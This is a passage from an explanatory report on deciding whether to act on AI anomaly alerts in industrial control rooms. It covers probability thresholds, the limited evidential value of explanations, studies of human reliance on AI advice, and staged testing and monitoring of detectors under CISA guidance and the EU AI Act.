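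The upstream comparison alone would also be enough, since it would raise the probability from 0.9% to 15%. It takes about a minute at the desk, so it makes sense to do it while the technician walks to the tank. The order of the two checks affects how soon the operator can justify acting, but not the final probability.

The formula compares acting with not acting, but at 14:15 the operator can also wait for the gauge reading, which does no harm as long as there is still time to prevent an overflow. The formula matters at 14:45, the latest time for action in the alert message. If the technician is stuck behind a locked gate by then but data from the upstream tank have supported the inflow reading, the 15% probability justifies closing the inlet.

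If neither check gives a result, the probability is still 0.9% and the operator needs a cheaper action. Suppose reducing the inflow to 2.0 cubic metres an hour costs a tenth as much as an unnecessary closure but prevents the same overflow. *L* is then 200 times *C* and the threshold is 0.5%, so the alert alone justifies the reduction.

*C* may grow the longer the action continues. Closing the inlet for five minutes might do almost no harm, but closing it for half an hour could run the tank dry if the level display is right. The operator should therefore set a time to review the action.

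Engineers should work out these thresholds in advance and put the resulting instructions in the alert message, so that operators do not have to estimate the cost of an overflow while responding to it. Engineers should not weigh a possible death against lost production. For hazards that could kill someone, the owner needs protection systems and fixed limits that apply however unlikely the alert seems.

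### When there are only seconds

A power-grid operator may have far less time. Suppose an alert warns that a transmission line is overloaded, and the operator has 20 seconds to decide whether to shift power to other lines. Nobody can inspect the line or phone a substation in that time. Protective relays will disconnect the line if it reaches their limits, whether or not the operator believes the alert.

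The operator can still compare the readings from the two ends of the line, which should differ only by the small amount of power lost along it. The system should make this comparison automatically and show the result in the alert. If the alert alone is 0.9% likely to be true and the action threshold is 4.8%, the result of the comparison must have a likelihood ratio of at least 5.6 to justify action. If the far end also shows an overload in 95% of true cases and 5% of false ones, seeing an overload there has a likelihood ratio of 19. This raises the probability to 15%, which is enough to justify shifting the power.

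The far-end meter is a separate instrument, so it helps detect a faulty meter. But its reading probably reaches the control room through the same systems, so it offers less protection against a manipulated display. Once the power flow is safe, the operator can look for a legitimate cause and more independent evidence, and reverse the action if the alert turns out to be false.

### Sites where nobody can look

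At an unstaffed site, an hour may be too short for anyone to get there and check. If the tank were a 90-minute drive away, it could overflow before anyone read the gauge. One incident can also affect many sites. ASIS International's *OT Experts Call For More Controls* reports that officials in Plymouth, Minnesota, found compromised controllers at two water towers and 14 sewer lift stations, and switched to manual operation until they had resolved the breach. If a crew needed 30 minutes for each site, including travel, it would take eight hours to visit all 16. The owner should therefore list in advance how long each site can run safely without control, so that crews can visit the most urgent ones first.

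Owners can also set up independent sources of evidence before they need them. A second level sensor should use a different measuring method and have its own power supply and communication link, because a duplicate connected to the same controller would share many of the first sensor's failures. A camera pointed at a mechanical gauge can replace a site visit if its images travel over a separate network. The electricity supplier's meter may show whether a pump is running, and customers' calls about low pressure can reveal a problem that doesn't appear on the control-room display.

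A float switch wired directly to the pump or inlet valve can stop the flow without relying on the controller, the network or an operator. It needs regular testing, since the high-level switch at Buncefield was not working when the tank overfilled.

If operators cannot check an alert independently, the owner may be able to justify acting on the alert alone by making the action less disruptive. For example, a second tank could keep customers supplied while the operator closes the inlet to the first, so a needless closure would cause very little harm.

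## Why a convincing explanation does not show that an alert is correct

Checking the gauge and the upstream tank raised the probability that the tank alert was true from 0.9% to 94%. A sensible explanation of the alert, read before those checks, would have raised it only to about 1.0%, because false alerts come with sensible explanations almost as often as true ones do.

### How much an explanation changes the odds

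Suppose the explanation points to a plausible sensor in 90% of true alerts and 80% of false ones, a likelihood ratio of 1.125. Of 10,000 tank alerts, 90 are true and 9,910 are false, so a plausible explanation accompanies 81 true alerts and 7,928 false ones. Seeing such an explanation raises the probability that the alert is true from 0.9% to only about 1.01%, which gives an operator almost no more reason to believe it.

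The 80% figure is invented but plausible. Attribution methods always rank some component first, and most components in a plant can fail, so "level sensor" is a believable answer at any time.

An implausible explanation is more informative than a plausible one. On the same figures, it accompanies 10% of true alerts and 20% of false ones, so it halves the odds that the alert is true and lowers the probability to 0.45%. If the explanation attributes a tank alert to the control-room clock, for example, the operator is right to trust the alert less.

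In the control-room example, closing the inlet required a 4.8% probability that the alert was true. An explanation would need a likelihood ratio of at least 5.6 to raise the probability to that level. For example, if it accompanied 90% of true alerts, it could accompany no more than 16% of false ones.

Some explanations might do this by showing a detail that differs between true and false alerts. Suppose the control-room display rounds levels to the nearest centimetre, but the historian also records the small fluctuations of a working sensor. If the historian's trace is completely flat in 90% of true alerts and 5% of false ones, a flat trace has a likelihood ratio of 18 and raises the probability that the alert is true to 14%. An explanation could therefore justify closing the inlet if it included the trace, but not if it only named the sensor.

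The trace helps because the operator had not already seen it. Software computes an explanation from the model and the readings, so the explanation cannot add any information about the tank that is not in the readings.

An explanation can also help if it contains a testable claim. The statement "The level should have risen by 6.7 cm" has a likelihood ratio of about 1, because the calculation gives the same answer whether the level sensor or the inflow meter is at fault. But the technician can use it to decide what to measure. The gauge reading that followed had a likelihood ratio of 95, so the operator should attribute the change in probability to that reading.

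### Faithful explanations of wrong outputs

A more faithful explanation does not show that an alert is correct, because it describes how the model produced a wrong output as accurately as how it produced a right one.

An unfaithful explanation can also accompany a true alert. Suppose the level sensor is stuck, but the message attributes the alert to a sudden drop in the outflow that never happened. An operator who checks the outflow trend and finds no drop may dismiss the alert. This is a good reason to want faithful explanations, but the owner still needs a separate way to find out whether the alerts are right.

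### Systems that verify themselves

Some designs treat the explanation as a check on the alert. Popoola, Bhattacharya and Govindarasu describe one, ExCYDER, in *Self-Verifying Anomaly Detection using Explainable AI for Cybersecurity of DER Networks*. It is meant to protect distributed energy resources, such as solar panels, batteries and electric vehicles connected to the grid. It monitors messages in DNP3, a protocol utilities use to communicate with field equipment. Unlike the tank's detector, it is a classifier trained on labelled attacks. The classifier, LightGBM, combines many small decision trees, each applying a series of yes-or-no rules to a message.

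For each alert, ExCYDER extracts the rules that led to the classification and calculates SHAP scores for the message's features, such as its destination port or the rate of returning packets. It then compares the two:

consistency = *w*₁ × overlap + *w*₂ × direction + *w*₃ × coverage

Overlap measures how many features appear both in the rules and among the highest SHAP scores. Direction measures whether the SHAP scores push the classification the same way as the rules do. Coverage is the share of total SHAP importance that the shared features account for. The *w*s are weights. If the consistency is at least 50%, the system labels the alert "verified". Otherwise, it labels it "unverified" and leaves it for an analyst to review.

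In earlier tests by Popoola and colleagues, the classifier had precision and recall above 99%. To test the verification step, they simulated 250 samples of traffic over seven minutes, which produced 121 malicious events. The average consistency was 44.6%, and the system verified 54.5% of alerts. Calculating the SHAP scores took 14.5 milliseconds per alert on average.

Those percentages correspond to 66 and 55 of the 121 malicious events. If all 121 were real attacks, as the description suggests, the system withheld the "verified" label from 55 real attacks, and the test included no false alerts for it to catch. An analyst who used the labels to set priorities in this test would have ranked nearly half of the attacks below the rest. According to the paper, the check reduces redundant or low-confidence alerts, but the paper gives no figures on whether verified alerts were right more often than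 unverified ones.

ExCYDER also blends the consistency score into the confidence that it shows the analyst:

new confidence = α × old confidence + (1 − α) × consistency

The researchers report that confidence changed by no more than 5% and take this as a sign that verification kept the classifier reliable. But the size of the change depends on α, the weight given to consistency. If the classifier is usually almost certain and consistency averages 44.6%, a change of five percentage points implies a weight of only about 9%. A weight that small would produce a small change whether or not the check worked.

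The rules and the SHAP scores describe the same model's response to the same message. If the model has learned to treat a harmless maintenance connection as an attack, both can attribute the alert to the same features of that connection. Anyone who controls the readings can also shape the explanation. Agreement therefore indicates consistency within the model, and confirmation that the alert is correct has to come from outside it, such as from the engineer who opened the connection.

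Disagreement between a rule path and SHAP does not show that an alert is wrong either. The rule path may describe only some of the trees, while SHAP covers the whole model, so the two can differ even when the classification is right. The score can detect an explanation that leaves out much of what the model did. On that reading, an average of 44.6% is a reason to doubt the explanations, and "explanation consistent" would be a more accurate label than "verified".

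A vendor could show that the label helps distinguish true alerts from false ones by reporting how often each kind receives it. If the system gave the label to 54.5% of true alerts and 54.5% of false alerts, the likelihood ratio would be 1, and the label would not change the probability that an alert is correct.

### What explanations do to people's decisions

Even an explanation that adds no evidence can change what people do. Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested this with online workers on three tasks. In two, the workers judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, and in the third they answered questions from the American law-school admission test. Many earlier studies had used an AI far more accurate than the participants, so any explanation that led people to follow the AI more often would also have made them more accurate. To avoid this,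 the researchers chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as an unaided person, at 84% for the reviews and 65% for the law-school questions.

Each condition had about 100 participants. Some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the review or a short written argument. On the beer reviews, people were 82% accurate alone, 89% with the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw an explanation. Adding an explanation to the answer and confidence did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the tasks.

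On the beer reviews and law-school questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, a change that the averages did not show. On the book reviews, people were more accurate with explanations when the AI was wrong, possibly because its mistakes there were easy to spot.

The researchers also tried showing arguments for the AI's two most likely answers whenever its confidence was low. People then agreed less with the uncertain answers, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. They had learned that the AI might be wrong, but not which answer was right. An alert that lists possible causes could have the same weakness if it gives operators no way to choose between them.

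In the task using beer reviews, more participants found the better explanations useful, but accuracy did not differ significantly. When a researcher had selected the highlights, 53% of participants found the explanations useful, compared with 38% when software had selected them. Only 17 participants, or 5%, described using explanations to check the AI's reasoning.

The tendency to agree more readily does far more damage when most outputs are wrong. Suppose an explanation makes people five percentage points more likely to accept any output, right or wrong:

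| Source of 1,000 outputs | Right outputs | Extra right outputs accepted | Extra wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in the review tasks | 840 | 42 | 8 |
| Tank detector | 9 | 0.45 | 50 |

This is a good trade for the reviews, but for the tank it means that operators accept about 110 extra false alerts for each extra true one. Even if an overflow costs 20 times as much as a needless closure, the explanations would do more harm than good. The five points are only an illustration, because operators who know their detector's record may be harder to persuade than online workers using an AI that is usually right. But a buyer should not assume that an explanation which helped in an experiment will help with a detector whose alerts are mostly false.

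*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), a critique of the field, cites research in which people took the presence of an explanation as a general sign of competence instead of judging its content. It also describes a neuroradiology study in which detailed, fluent explanations from the language model GPT-4 led people to defer to it even when its recommendations were wrong.

The critique recommends making users do some checking, for example by asking them why the AI might be wrong. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) describes an earlier experiment with such measures, which included making people wait before they saw an explanation. Participants accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers, but also fewer of its right ones. They performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so an owner who asks operators which design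 they prefer may choose the wrong one.

### When checking is cheap

People may accept wrong answers because checking them takes too much effort. Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this idea with mazes that had four possible exits, one of which was correct. An AI suggested an exit and was right exactly 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in pilot tests. Some participants also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze, and this path crossed a wall whenever the AI was wrong.

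In the first study, with 340 participants, the highlighted path made no clear difference in small and medium mazes. In the largest, a 50-by-50 grid, it reduced overreliance, and an exploratory analysis found that accuracy also rose. Following a highlighted path and looking for a wall is much quicker than solving a large maze.

The form of the explanation also mattered. People accepted more wrong answers when the same path was written out as directions ("left, left, up") than when it was highlighted. The researchers detected no difference between written directions and no explanation. When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer, although only 15 people saw this version. In another study, raising the bonus for each correct maze from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced overreliance.

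These results favour explanations that an operator can check at a glance, such as a plot of the displayed and calculated tank levels, over a paragraph describing the same difference. But every mistake in the mazes was visible in the explanation itself, which is not the case in a plant. When a faulty inflow meter triggers the tank alert, the operator can follow every step of the calculation, find the arithmetic correct and still be misled, because the error is in the meter.

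In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) propose a general theory that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it helps a person verify the answer. They consider its faithfulness to the model's reasoning largely irrelevant to this. For example, a faithful account of how a model predicted that a defendant would reoffend does not let a judge check the prediction, but a path drawn through a maze lets anyone check that it reaches the exit.

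They sorted 29 results from earlier studies by whether the explanation allowed verification, and asked whether people and AI together did better than either alone:

| Explanation allowed verification | Results | Better together | Not better together | Better, but perhaps not because of the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| No | 24 | 0 | 21 | 3 |

In the last three cases, people did as well with only the AI's answer and confidence as they did with an explanation. Two of these cases come from the experiments by Bansal and colleagues. The split is striking and fits the theory, but Fok and Weld already knew the results when they decided which explanations allowed verification. The five successes also involved only mazes and question answering, and most of the studies were not designed to test the theory.

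Control-room alerts are easier to verify than answers to many of the tasks in the table. Nobody can know at the time of the decision whether a defendant will reoffend, but a technician can measure the current water level in the tank. An alert that forecasts a fault ten minutes ahead is harder to check because there may be nothing to measure yet.

A check can also refute an explanation without showing whether the alert is correct. Fok and Weld note that if a proposed path through a maze crosses a wall, the maze may still have a valid path. Similarly, if a message gives condensation on the level sensor as the cause and the technician finds the sensor dry, the explanation is wrong. The sensor may still have failed for another reason, so the operator has to check the level.

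### Studies closer to the control room

Online workers solving mazes differ from operators in obvious ways. Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, used a more realistic setting, a simulated control room for a formaldehyde plant. The paper reports 47 participants, all graduate students in chemical engineering, but its group sizes of 23 and 25 add up to 48. Both groups had procedures on screen, and one also had an AI system that identified the likely cause of a problem, showed the relevant steps and suggested exact control settings.

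In three scenarios of 15 to 18 minutes each, participants dealt with failures such as a loss of nitrogen pressure in a tank. The group with the AI reacted sooner, restored the plant faster and reported a lower workload. Participants in this group also took control actions closer to those in the operating manual, the study's measure of accuracy. But the consequences for the plant, such as shutdowns and overheating, were about the same in both groups.

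The paper's results on situational awareness, meaning how well people understand what the plant is doing and what it will do next, are inconsistent. The abstract and conclusion report that the AI increased it, but the comparison of the two groups and the discussion report lower scores with the AI. If the lower scores are right, participants using the AI handled the failures faster but understood the plant less well, which could matter when the AI's advice is wrong.

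The experiment cannot show what happens when the AI's suggestions are wrong, because the researchers treated them as optimal. It also compared having recommendations with having none, so the effect of the explanations is unknown. The benefit shrank in the hardest scenario, where a second failure set off many alarms. In that scenario, the AI group's accuracy fell and its reported workload rose.

One participant largely ignored the AI and failed the task, but then gave the AI a higher trust rating than did a participant who had followed it. Abbas and colleagues suggest that this person believed following the advice would have led to a better result. Whatever the reason, the trust rating was not evidence of whether the person had used the system.

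*Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control* (Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues, 2025) isolated the effect of the explanation. The 21 participants were 11 experts, most of them instructors, and 10 students near the end of their training. An algorithm proposed course changes to keep aircraft apart. One display showed only the proposed solution. The other added a heat map of the alternatives the algorithm had explored, with green for safe routes and red for routes that would bring aircraft within seven nautical miles of each other.

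A controller could use the heat map to see whether an aircraft could turn left instead of right, so the map is more useful for checking than a list of important inputs. But the map and the proposal came from the same algorithm and the same aircraft positions, so the map could not expose an error in those positions.

Brain recordings indicated a lower mental workload with the heat map (*p* = 0.034), and participants were more willing to use that version (*p* = 0.048). The heat map did not significantly change a measure of acceptance based on brain activity, or how much participants thought the tool would help their performance. A common correction for testing four measures would require *p* to be below 0.0125, which neither positive result meets.

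Cartocci and colleagues did not measure how quickly or accurately the controllers resolved conflicts. A lower workload could mean that the heat map made the proposal easier to assess, which would improve safety, or that people assessed it less carefully, which would reduce it. In interviews, the experts preferred the plain display and worried that the heat map would hide important information. Some participants, especially students, doubted their own solutions when the AI proposed something different.

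Taken together, the four sets of experiments measured quite different things:

| Experiment | Accuracy | Decisions when the AI was wrong | Attitudes | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews and law-school questions | No significant gain from explanations | Worse on two tasks, better on one | Explanations with hand-picked highlights more popular | Not measured |
| Mazes | Higher in hard mazes | Better in hard mazes | Easily checked explanations valued more | Not measured |
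| Simulated chemical plant | Closer to the manual, similar consequences | Not tested | No comparison between groups | Lower, by questionnaire |
| Air traffic control | Not measured | Not tested | More willing to use heat maps | Lower, by brain recording |

The two experiments closest to a control room did not test decisions when the AI was wrong, as it would be in more than 99% of the tank's alerts. A vendor who cites lower workload or higher trust has not shown that operators can recognise a false alert.

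### What explanations are good for

Fok and Weld limit their argument to individual decisions. They accept that faithful explanations may still help people debug a model or judge whether it will work in new conditions. For those purposes, engineers need an accurate account of how the model reached a wrong output.

Explanations of many alerts can reveal a pattern that one explanation cannot. Suppose an engineer reviews the tank's false alerts and finds that half of them followed the cleaning of the inflow meter, each with the same small mismatch between the flows and the level. If a technician recalibrates the meter after each cleaning and those alerts stop, false alerts fall from 100 to 50 per 100 days, and precision rises from 0.9% to 1.8%. That is still low, but the improvement is about eight times that from reading a plausible explanation of a single alert.

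The engineer has to confirm the cause before changing anything. Suppressing alerts after a cleaning would also hide the fault if a level sensor stuck on the same day.

Explanations can also show that a detector has learned the wrong thing. In ExCYDER, the destination port of a message was among the most influential features, and Popoola and colleagues take this ranking as confirmation that the model had learned meaningful behaviour. They may be right, but if the simulated attacks happened to use particular ports, the model might miss the same attacks on others. The ranking therefore gives engineers a reason to test the model on attacks that use different ports.

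For diagnosis, the main benefit of a ranking is speed, because it narrows the search, but some of that speed comes from not looking elsewhere. In the review experiments, 29 participants said they used the highlighted words to skim the text, and Bansal and colleagues warn that a reader could stop at a highlighted positive sentence and miss a negative ending. Similarly, a technician sent to check only the level sensor could find it working and miss a leak in the tank.

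Training allows more time for questions. Participants in the air-traffic study thought heat maps would be more valuable for training and planning than for live control, because the maps could help trainees understand how the algorithm reached its solutions. The participants also worried that relying on AI too early would shape trainees' strategies. An instructor could reduce that risk by having trainees diagnose recorded alerts before seeing the explanations, and by including many false alerts with convincing explanations.

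## Testing explained alerts before and during use

A detector, an explanation method and a message format can each work well alone but lead to bad decisions when operators use them together. Testing in stages lets an owner find such problems while mistakes still do little harm. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* recommends starting on equipment built for testing, moving to realistic systems that do not run the plant, and only then testing in production. CISA and Australia's national cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) published the guidance on 3 December 2025 with seven other agencies from the United States, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

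An acceptance test for explained alerts can follow the same order:

| Stage | What to measure | Result that should stop the project |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of recorded data | False alerts per day, separate events detected, time left to act | More false alerts than crews can check, or no improvement on a simple rule |
| Simulated faults | Detection rate for each type of fault, whether the listed causes include the true one | Alerts that come too late, or a recommended action that is unsafe under any listed cause |
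| Silent running beside existing alarms | False alerts per week, late or missing data | A false-alert rate clearly above the target, or any effect on the control system |
| Operator trial | Correct acceptance, correct rejection, time, missed events | No more correct rejections than without explanations, or fewer correct acceptances |
| Limited release | Confirmed outcomes, workload, use of the off switch | An unsafe action that followed from the message, or an off switch that fails |

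The owner should write down the stopping results before testing begins, because a team that has spent months on a detector will be tempted to relax them. If a stage fails, the team can fix the problem and repeat the test, but only with fresh data.

### Replaying recorded data

In a replay, engineers feed the detector several months of the plant's own records in time order. The records should come from after the training period and include start-ups, maintenance and more than one season. If engineers pick test readings at random from the whole record, the detector will have trained on readings taken seconds before and after them, and the test will overstate its performance.

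The engineers should run a simple rule, such as the tank's mass balance, on the same data. If the mass balance detects the same events with fewer false alerts, they have no reason to continue with the learned detector. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise owners to consider whether an established tool meets their needs before they choose AI.

Most plants have few recorded faults to replay, so vendors tend to offer benchmark results instead. These can mislead in several ways.

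Some benchmark attacks drive a reading so far outside its usual range that an ordinary alarm would go off. A buyer should therefore ask how many of the detected attacks the existing alarms would have missed.

Benchmarks also contain few attacks. A detector that catches 9 of a benchmark's 10 attacks could have a true detection rate between 56% and almost 100%, and that range assumes the buyer's plant will face similar attacks.

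Developers can also tune a detector on the test data, sometimes without meaning to. Suppose a detector catches half of all attacks at every setting, and its developers try 20 settings on the same 10 attacks. If the results are independent, there is about a two-in-three chance that at least one setting will catch eight or more. Results from similar settings are usually correlated, which makes the effect smaller, but developers should still choose settings on one set of attacks and report results on another.

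The most misleading practice is to count every reading in an attack as detected when the detector has flagged only one. Suppose a test record has 10,000 one-minute readings, including 10 attacks of 100 minutes each, and a useless detector flags 1% of readings at random. On average, it flags 10 of the 1,000 attack readings and 90 of the 9,000 normal ones. It has a 63.4% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of flagging at least one reading in a given attack, so this practice counts an average of about 634 attack readings as detected instead of 10.

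| Scoring method | Attack readings credited | Normal readings flagged | Precision | Recall | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each reading counts separately | 10 | 90 | 10% | 1% | 0.02 |
| One flagged reading earns the whole attack | 634 | 90 | 88% | 63% | 0.74 |

The detector's outputs are random guesses in both rows. Its F1 score rises from 0.02 to 0.74 only because the scoring method changes, and a vendor could present the higher score as a respectable result.

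Testers can spot the guessing by counting separate attacks and daily false alerts. The random detector would still catch about six of the ten attacks, but its 90 false flags amount to 14 a day. Engineers can make the test harder to pass by luck if they count an attack as detected only when the alert leaves enough time to respond. If the alert had to come within 30 minutes of the start of an attack, the random detector would catch only 26% of attacks. A buyer should ask what a random detector would score under the vendor's rules.

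### Injecting simulated faults

Simulated faults make up for the shortage of real ones. Engineers know when each simulated fault began and what caused it, so they can test the alert's explanation as well as the detection.

The simplest method is to alter a recording, for example by freezing the tank's level reading at 0.80 m from 14:00. But the rest of the recording shows what the plant did when the level reading was correct. With a frozen sensor, the controller would have responded to the false level and might have left the inlet valve open for longer. Altered recordings are adequate for faults that the controller does not react to. For other faults, the engineers need a simulator or a test rig that includes a real controller. CISA and ASD's ACSC note that virtual controllers can speed up testing when engineers do not need to model physical effects, but the tank test here depends on those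 effects.

The faults should include small and slow ones, because large sudden ones are the easiest to detect. For the tank, the engineers could simulate leaks from 0.1 to 1.0 cubic metres an hour, a level sensor that drifts by a few millimetres a day, and a replay of yesterday's readings. The engineers would learn the smallest leak that the detector reliably finds, which is more useful than an average over all faults. Sixty simulated faults of one type are enough for a rough estimate. If the detector catches 54, its true detection rate for that type is probably between 80% and 95%.

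Harmless changes belong in the test too, such as a newly cleaned flow meter or a pipe that someone is filling. The engineers can then see whether the message for a false alert would help an operator recognise it. For each alert, they should check whether:

- the list of possible causes includes the true one
- the suggested check would distinguish that cause from the others
- the recommended action would be safe whichever listed cause was true

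If an alert message prompts an action that is safe when a level sensor is stuck but dangerous when an inflow meter is faulty, the project should stop until engineers have changed the message.

The engineers should also test the detector with its data feed disconnected. If the screen still shows "no anomalies", operators will think the plant is healthy when the detector is broken.

Someone other than the detector's developers should choose the final set of faults and reveal them only after the developers have locked all the settings.

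### Running silently beside existing alarms

Next, the detector receives live data but sends its alerts to an engineer instead of the control room. The engineer compares each alert with the existing alarms, the maintenance log and, where possible, a physical measurement. Some alerts may be true, so the engineer has to see every alert at once and phone the operators if there is danger.

The detector must not be able to affect the plant during this stage. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend pushing data from the plant network to an AI system, so that the AI system never has a standing connection into the network.

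Silent running gives the best estimate of the false-alert rate. Suppose the owner will accept one false alert a week and runs the detector for 12 weeks. A detector that meets this target will raise 12 false alerts on average, with only about a 2% chance of 20 or more, so 20 is a reasonable number at which to stop. The tank detector, with one false alert a day, would reach 20 in less than three weeks.

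Silent running shows very little about whether the detector would catch a real fault. If real events occur once every 100 days on average, there is a 43% chance that none will occur in 12 weeks. Twelve weeks without an alert may show that false alerts are rare, but only the simulated faults can test detection.

### Designing the operator trial

Earlier control-room experiments left out wrong AI advice, so an owner's trial should consist largely of false alerts. Operators work through recorded or simulated incidents in one of three groups:

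| Group | What the alert contains |
|---|---|
| No explanation | "Tank 1: abnormal readings" and the usual trends |
| Attribution | The same, with a ranked list of sensors and actuators |
| Checkable message | The same, with the expected value, possible causes, best check and deadline |

Every group needs access to the same checks. Operators who ask for a gauge reading receive one after a realistic delay. Without these checks, the trial would measure only how persuasive each message is. If only the third group could get the gauge reading, any improvement might come from the reading and not from the message.

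The owner has to define the trial's outcomes carefully. Correct acceptance means taking a suitable protective action after a true alert. Correct rejection means closing a false alert for a sound reason and without a disruptive action. Sending a technician to measure the water counts as neither, because it is a sensible response to both kinds of alert. The trial should also record how long each decision takes and include some real faults for which the detector raises no alert, because operators who rely on the detector may miss them.

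Overall accuracy is a poor measure of success. In the tank's normal service, an operator who rejected every alert would be right 99.1% of the time and would miss every real event. Tests therefore need to score correct acceptance and correct rejection separately.

The mix of true and false alerts in the trial is a compromise. At the tank's real ratio, a trial with 450 false alerts would include only about four true ones. If half the alerts were true, operators would learn to trust them more than they should at work. One option is to use five false alerts for every true one and warn participants that true alerts are rarer at the plant.

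Tests should include some false alerts with convincing explanations and some true alerts with explanations that point to the wrong sensor. Operators who check the plant should do well on both.

### How many alerts the trial needs

Suppose operators without an explanation correctly reject 60% of false alerts, and the owner hopes that the checkable message will raise this to 75%. The approximate number of false alerts that each group must judge is:

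*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.75 × 0.25) / (0.75 − 0.60)² = 149

The value 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive result to 5%, and 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. With five false alerts for every true one, three groups would need a total of about 450 false alerts and 90 true ones.

This calculation assumes that every decision is independent, but a cautious operator may reject every alert. If each person judges *m* false alerts and the correlation between one person's decisions is *ρ*, the required number of false alerts grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. With 10 false alerts each and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9. Each group then needs about 283 false alerts, or about 28 operators, for a total of about 85 operators.

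Few control rooms employ that many operators. The owner could run the trial jointly with other sites or show every operator all three formats, using different incidents and varying the order. The second option needs fewer people, but an operator who learns to check the mass balance from one format may keep doing so with the others.

A smaller trial, with 50 independent decisions on false alerts in each group, would have about an 80% chance of detecting a large improvement, such as a rise in correct decisions from 60% to 85%. If it finds no difference, the message may still have a modest benefit. The 10 true alerts in each group would be too few to rule out a substantial fall in how often operators correctly accept them, so the owner should add more true alerts if a missed event could do serious harm.

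If only the explanation fails the trial, the owner can keep the detector and show the explanation to engineers instead of operators.

### Releasing the system with an off switch

The first release should cover a small part of the plant, such as one tank, and leave every existing alarm and protection system in place. The shift supervisor should be able to switch off the alerts without calling the vendor. Switching them off must not affect the control system, and the screen must show clearly that they are off. Crews should practise switching them off before the release and regularly afterwards, as they would with any other emergency control.

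CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend that owners set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems. For the tank, the owner could switch off the alerts if more than five are false in a week, if the detector misses any event it should have caught, or if the data feed is more than two minutes late. The agencies also advise owners to negotiate contracts that let the operator disable AI features, and to ask vendors to disclose any sign that the AI can give improper advice.

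### Monitoring after release

Monitoring requires a record of each alert. The system should store the readings, the model version, the threshold, the attribution scores with their baseline, and the exact message the operator saw. The same record should include the operator's decision and reason and, later, the confirmed outcome. Logs should also identify the AI system separately from people and other machines, as CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend. Investigators can then tell whether a person or the software took a particular step.

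Unchecked alerts make it hard to calculate precision. Suppose operators check 30 of 100 alerts and find that 3 are true. Precision among the checked alerts is 10%, but over all 100 it could be anywhere from 3% to 73%, because the other 70 could all be false or all be true. Operators probably check the alerts that look most convincing, so the checked ones are not a fair sample. The owner can solve this by having a technician also check a random sample of the dismissed alerts.

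Operators also need a separate precision figure for each type of alert. The tank's level alerts were right 3 times out of 368. If another type, such as "pump running without flow", was right 20 times out of 40, the combined precision would be 5.6%, which describes neither type. Operators relying on that figure would trust the level alerts too much and the pump alerts too little.

Missed events leave no alert to review. Engineers can look for them in maintenance records and manual gauge readings, and can run the same set of simulated faults on a copy of the detector every month.

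Software can detect drift in the readings by comparing each sensor's recent range and its relations with other sensors against the data used for calibration. It can detect drift in the attributions by tracking how often each component ranks first. If the inflow meter's share of first-place rankings rises from 10% to 45%, the meter may be getting dirty, or a retrained model may be using it differently. One alert a day gives only about 30 rankings a month, so the software should also calculate attributions for a regular sample of normal readings.

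*Drift detection on feature attributions for monitoring visual reinforcement learning models* tested this kind of monitoring in a simulated port, with scenarios that included too many obstacles and attacks on vessels. It reports that the method balanced detecting and explaining irregular behaviour well but needs more powerful hardware. The monitored model worked from images, so an owner would have to retest the method on plant readings. Stable attributions do not show that a detector is still accurate, since a model can keep making the same mistake for the same reason.

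Some changes should trigger new tests without waiting for drift to appear:

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| New sensor, pump or pipe | Simulated faults and silent running |
| New operating routine or setpoint | Replay of recent data and silent running |
| Retrained detector or new threshold | Replay, simulated faults and silent running |
| New message format or language model | Checks of the message on simulated faults, and a small operator trial |

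The simulated faults are the essential part of the repeat test. Koistinen and colleagues found that recalibrating the threshold can restore the false-alert rate without restoring the system's ability to detect faults.

### What the joint guidance says about explanations

CISA and ASD's ACSC tell owners to learn how often a system produces false positives and false negatives, and to compare the false positives with the base rate of true positives. For the tank, the comparison is between 100 false alerts and 0.9 true ones.

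The guidance also recommends training staff to check AI output against other sensor readings, such as vibration, temperature and voltage, and against their own senses. Staff should know in advance what to do if the output is wrong.

The agencies say language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, partly because the models can produce plausible but false information. In the tank example, a language model could explain the mismatch between the flows and the level, but the instruction to reduce the inflow should come from text that engineers have approved.

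The agencies are less consistent about explainable AI. They suggest that operators request explanations to help them understand and validate outputs, but they also call it an open question whether explainability tools are adequate for operational technology. Their doubt is better supported, because an explanation adds no independent evidence that the output is correct.

The guidance is voluntary and creates no legal duties.

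### When the EU AI Act applies

Most duties in the European Union's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems. For infrastructure, these are AI systems intended as safety components in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, interpret this category narrowly. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's briefing on the draft, a system qualifies only if the organisation using it has also been designated a critical entity by its government. The same detector could therefore be high-risk at one water company and not at another.

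In July, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) changed the definition of a safety component. The term now covers components intended to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of people or property, and components whose failure would endanger them. Systems used solely for non-safety aspects of tasks such as user assistance or performance optimisation do not count, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

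The European Commission's draft examples show how fine the distinction can be for an anomaly detector:

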